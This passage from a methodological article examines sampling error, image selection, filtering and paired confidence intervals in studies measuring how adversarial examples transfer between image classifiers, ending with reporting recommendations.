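With p = 0.5 and n = 1,000, the standard deviation is 1.58 points. The highest and lowest of 10,000 such samples are typically about 7.7 standard deviations apart, or roughly 12 points. For the two transformers, the standard deviation is 1.53 points, because the average transfer rate is a little below 50% and each sample takes about 5% of the pool without replacement. The expected gap is then 11.8 points, close to the observed 12.5.

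The size of the gap also depends on how many draws the researcher makes:

| Number of draws | Expected gap between lowest and highest (calculated) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 4.7 points |
| 100 | 7.7 points |
| 1,000 | 9.9 points |
| 10,000 | 11.8 points |
| 1,000,000 | 14.9 points |

If two researchers each drew one sample, their transfer rates would usually be much closer than the headline suggests. The rates would differ by more than 4.2 points only about one time in 20.

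### Why the gap cannot reveal a source effect

The formula uses only the transfer rate and the number of images. It therefore gives the same result if 45% of images always transfer and the rest never do, or if every image has a 45% chance of transferring and the attack is run once on each. In both cases, 45% of the recorded outcomes are transfers, and random samples of those outcomes vary by the same amount. A gap of 12.5 points is therefore not evidence for or against the source image mattering.

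Running the attack again on the draw with the highest transfer rate, 51.2%, would show whether the images or chance produced that rate. With new perturbations, the rate would stay near 51.2% if the images decide the outcome and fall back to about 44.7% if chance does. The large difference between images sorted by fragility or confidence is better evidence for a source effect in this study, because random draws would not produce it.

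The gap in perturbation size is more informative, because an average length can vary more when the individual lengths differ more. A gap of 1.01 implies a standard deviation of about 2.8 among the perturbations that transferred, which is substantial given their average length of 6.5. The calculation can't show how much of that variation comes from the images. The L∞ sizes in the supplement are given to only two decimal places, which is too coarse for the same check.

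### Trimming the extremes

Ozbulak and colleagues then removed the images with the highest and lowest values of Q, the ratio of a model's second-largest class probability to its largest. They report that this reduced the gap in transfer from 12.5 to 7.6 points, the gap in L2 size from 1.01 to 0.71 and the gap in L∞ size from 0.03 to 0.01. The 7.6-point transfer gap is for the 9,511 images left after removing a quarter from each end, but the L2 gap of 0.71 is for the 15,219 left after removing a tenth from each end.

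A smaller pool narrows the gap somewhat, because random draws from it overlap more. The table compares the published gaps for the two transformers with the gaps expected from random sampling, assuming no image appears twice in a draw.

| Pool of images | Size | Average transfer | Observed gap (points) | Expected gap (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 19,025 | 44.7% | 12.5 | 11.8 |
| Lowest tenth by Q | 1,904 | 27.5% | 7.6 | 7.5 |
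| Lowest quarter by Q | 4,758 | 32.2% | 9.5 | 10.1 |
| Highest quarter by Q | 4,758 | 63.0% | 11.8 | 10.5 |
| Highest tenth by Q | 1,904 | 72.8% | 8.2 | 7.5 |
| Without the top and bottom tenths | 15,219 | 43.5% | 8.5 | 11.7 |
| Without the top and bottom quarters | 9,511 | 42.0% | 7.6 | 11.4 |

Sampling explains the first five rows to within 1.3 points, but not the last two. Going from 19,025 images to 9,511 should have reduced the gap only from 11.8 to 11.4. Removing extreme images can't account for the rest of the drop, because each remaining example still either transfers or doesn't, and 42% do. Samples of about 2,000 images instead of 1,000 would give a gap of 7.6, but the paper doesn't describe such a change.

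This pair also shows the largest shortfall. Across the seven pairs in the supplement, the average PGD gap fell from 12.5 to 8.8 points, whereas the fall expected from sampling was from 11.2 to 10.7. Some gaps for the other attacks are also larger or smaller than the formula predicts. For Carlini-Wagner examples transferred from ViT-L to AlexNet, for instance, the observed gap was 12.1 points and the expected gap was 7.8. Simple random draws would very rarely produce a difference that large, so some of the published gaps may not come from the procedure as described.

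Another drawback of trimming is that it gives the transfer rate for images of middling confidence rather than for ordinary images. A researcher can get steadier results without discarding images by taking a fixed share of the sample from each range of Q. This reduces the sampling variance by the share of variance that Q explains. For transfer from ViT-L to AlexNet, that share is about 30%, so the standard deviation would fall from 1.50 to about 1.26 points. Between the two transformers, Q explains only 4% to 6% of the variance, so the standard deviation would hardly change.

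### More images or more perturbations

A source effect makes a transfer rate less reliable when a study averages many outcomes for each image. In their first CIFAR-10 experiment, Katzir and Elovici tested 100 perturbations of each of 100 images on 100 networks, which gives a million outcomes. If those outcomes were independent, the average transfer rate of 36% would have a standard error of only 0.05 points. A source effect would make the error larger, because outcomes from the same image would be correlated and the sample has only 100 images.

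Let V be the variance of q, the fraction of networks that an example fools, and let s be the source share. With n images and k perturbations of each, the standard error of the average is

√(V(s + (1 − s)/k) / n)

Increasing k reduces only the second part. For the CIFAR-10 experiment, V is about 0.20 and s is at most 0.82. At that upper limit, the same 10,000 attacks could have given very different precision:

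| Images | Perturbations per image | Standard error (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 4.1 points |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.3 points |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0.6 points |

Even if the source share were 0.53, the lowest value consistent with the published figures, 100 images would leave a standard error of 3.3 points. To estimate the average accurately, a study should therefore use more images rather than more perturbations per image. It still needs at least two perturbations of each image to estimate the source share.

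### Comparing two attacks on the same images

Many transfer papers try to show that a new attack beats an older one, and the comparison is much more precise if both attacks use the same images. Suppose attack A fools the target on 500 of 1,000 images and attack B on 460, a difference of 4 percentage points. Both succeed on 420 images, A alone on 80, B alone on 40, and neither on the other 460.

The 880 images on which the attacks agree cancel out, and only the 120 disagreements contribute to the uncertainty. The standard error of the difference is

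√(80 + 40 − (80 − 40)²/1,000) / 1,000 ≈ 0.011

or 1.1 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 1.9 to 6.1 points. If each attack had used its own random sample of 1,000 images, the standard error would be 2.2 points and the interval would run from about −0.4 to 8.4. The researcher could not then rule out that the attacks are equally good. Separate samples would need about 4,200 images each to match the precision of the paired comparison.

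A researcher who has only the published success rates can't calculate this interval, even if every paper used the same images. Rates of 50% and 46% could come from as few as 40 disagreements, if A succeeds wherever B does, or as many as 960, if they never succeed on the same image. The standard error could therefore be anywhere from 0.6 to 3.1 points.

The size of the difference between two attacks also depends on the choice of images, even when both attacks are tested on the same ones. For transfer from ViT-L to AlexNet, MI-FGSM beat PGD by 60 points over all the images in Ozbulak and colleagues' supplement. The difference was 79 points in the tenth of images with the lowest Q and 11 points in the tenth with the highest, where PGD already succeeded 88% of the time. The three attacks ranked in the same order in the top and bottom tenths for all seven pairs of models. But these attacks differ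 greatly in strength, and the ranking of more closely matched attacks could still change with the images.

### The standard set of 1,000 images

Many papers use a fixed set of 1,000 images from a competition at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference instead of drawing their own sample. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) uses it to compare a new attack with six others. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark, uses it to compare many types of attack, mostly with a ResNet-50 as the surrogate. *Towards more transferable adversarial attack in black-box manner* (2025) tests on a subset of ImageNet, which it describes as the convention.

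For the competition described in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018), the organizers collected pictures that had never appeared in a public dataset, so that contestants would be unlikely to overfit to a familiar one. They labelled the pictures with a classifier trained on ImageNet and checked the labels by hand. Contestants received 1,000 images for developing their methods, and the organizers kept another 5,000 secret for the final judging.

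The image set now in common use is probably the development set, since both have the same number of images. If so, researchers have spent years measuring progress on images that the organizers meant for practice. A researcher who tries 20 variants of an attack and keeps the best is selecting partly for luck on those images. If none of the 20 is better than the baseline, and each measured difference has a standard error of 1.1 points, the best may still appear to beat the baseline by up to 2 points.

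The labelling method may also have favored easy images. If the organizers dropped the images that their classifier got wrong, the set contains only images that at least one 2017 model classified correctly. Every transfer rate measured on the set would share this bias, along with any sampling error from the original selection of images. With 1,000 images, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way, and repeating the experiment on the same images does not reduce it.

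A shared set of test images is still useful because it allows paired comparisons between papers, provided the papers report results for each image and use the same settings. For example, the 2026 benchmark shrinks the images from 299 to 224 pixels a side, so its inputs differ from those of a study that keeps the original size.

### Filtering for correct and confident predictions

A reported transfer rate can depend more on how the study treats images that the target already misclassifies than on which images it draws. Suppose a target gets 20% of the unaltered images wrong, and an attack fools it on 30% of the rest. If the study removes the misclassified images first, the transfer rate is 30%. If it keeps them and counts every wrong label as a success, the rate is about 44%. With this second method, a target that is equally hard to fool but gets only 5% of unaltered images wrong would have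 a rate of about 34%, and would look more robust only because it is more accurate.

In *SoK*, a review of 164 black-box attacks, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) note that the evaluations they surveyed consider only correctly labelled images. Which images qualify depends on which models must label them correctly. Ozbulak and colleagues required this of every model in their study, which makes the test set depend on the weakest model.

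Petrov and Hospedales (2019), in *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, filtered much more strictly. They used just under 500 ImageNet images that five models all classified correctly with a confidence of at least 0.98. They wanted images far from any decision boundary so that random changes would be less likely to fool a model. At that confidence, the second most likely class has a probability of at most 0.02, so every image has a logit margin of at least 3.9 on all five models.

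This filter deals with random noise, but it also removes most of the images from which adversarial examples transfer easily, because models tend to classify those images with less confidence. A transfer rate measured on the remaining images therefore can't substitute for the rate on ordinary images.

Petrov and Hospedales also took all their images from five randomly chosen classes, about 100 from each. Transfer outcomes are probably more similar within a class than between classes, since dogs transferred almost twice as often as birds in the ImageNet study. If outcomes within a class had a correlation of only 0.05, these 500 images would estimate the average transfer rate for ImageNet about as precisely as 84 images from unrelated classes.

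### Easy settings hide differences between attacks

Suya and colleagues criticize most evaluations for relying on the success rate alone and ignoring how success varies between examples and tasks. They also found that many comparisons use settings where almost every attack succeeds nearly 100% of the time. When they halved the perturbation budget to 8/255, success fell below 60% in some cases, and against a target trained to resist attack, the best and worst methods differed by up to 30 percentage points. They recommend including small perturbation budgets, robust targets and targeted attacks. Difficult source images would also make differences between attacks easier to measure, because they too would keep success rates from all being close to 100%.

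The number of steps an attack runs can change its reported success rate far more than sampling error can. When Suya and colleagues let one attack run for enough steps, instead of stopping after the customary number, its targeted success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80%, a larger change than any random draw of 1,000 images could produce. They therefore recommend running each attack until its success rate levels off, and giving competing attacks equal computing time instead of equal numbers of steps. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023), a benchmark of more than 30 attacks, also aims for fairer comparison and emphasizes how researchers combine methods and choose models.

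### What a transfer study should report

A study should publish the list of its source images and the rule for choosing them, including which models had to classify them correctly. The rule should be as explicit as the criteria Fenaux and colleagues gave for selecting their attacks, which were an L∞ budget, working public code and coverage of the main types of attack. The study should also report each target's accuracy on the unaltered images, so that readers can see how many errors the target makes without the attack.

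It also needs the matched noise baseline described earlier, with a count of the images on which the attack succeeds but noise does not. Subtracting the average success rate of noise from that of the attack gives this number only if the attack also succeeds on every image where noise does.

Most of the other checks require results for individual images, so the study should record the predicted label and perturbation size for each combination of image, attack, surrogate, target and run. Testing ten attacks on 1,000 images against ten targets produces only 100,000 rows. Other researchers could use this file to apply a different filter, compare a new attack with the old ones image by image, or look for images that behave differently under different attacks. Ozbulak and colleagues released a list of their fragile images along with their per-image statistics.

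A comparison between attacks should report a paired confidence interval and the number of images on which each attack alone succeeded. If researchers average over several targets or repeated runs, they should calculate the interval by resampling whole images, keeping all of an image's outcomes together. Treating 1,000 images tested on ten targets as 10,000 separate images would give a standard error of 0.5 points for a rate near 50%, but the true figure could be as high as 1.6 points if each image fools either every target or none.
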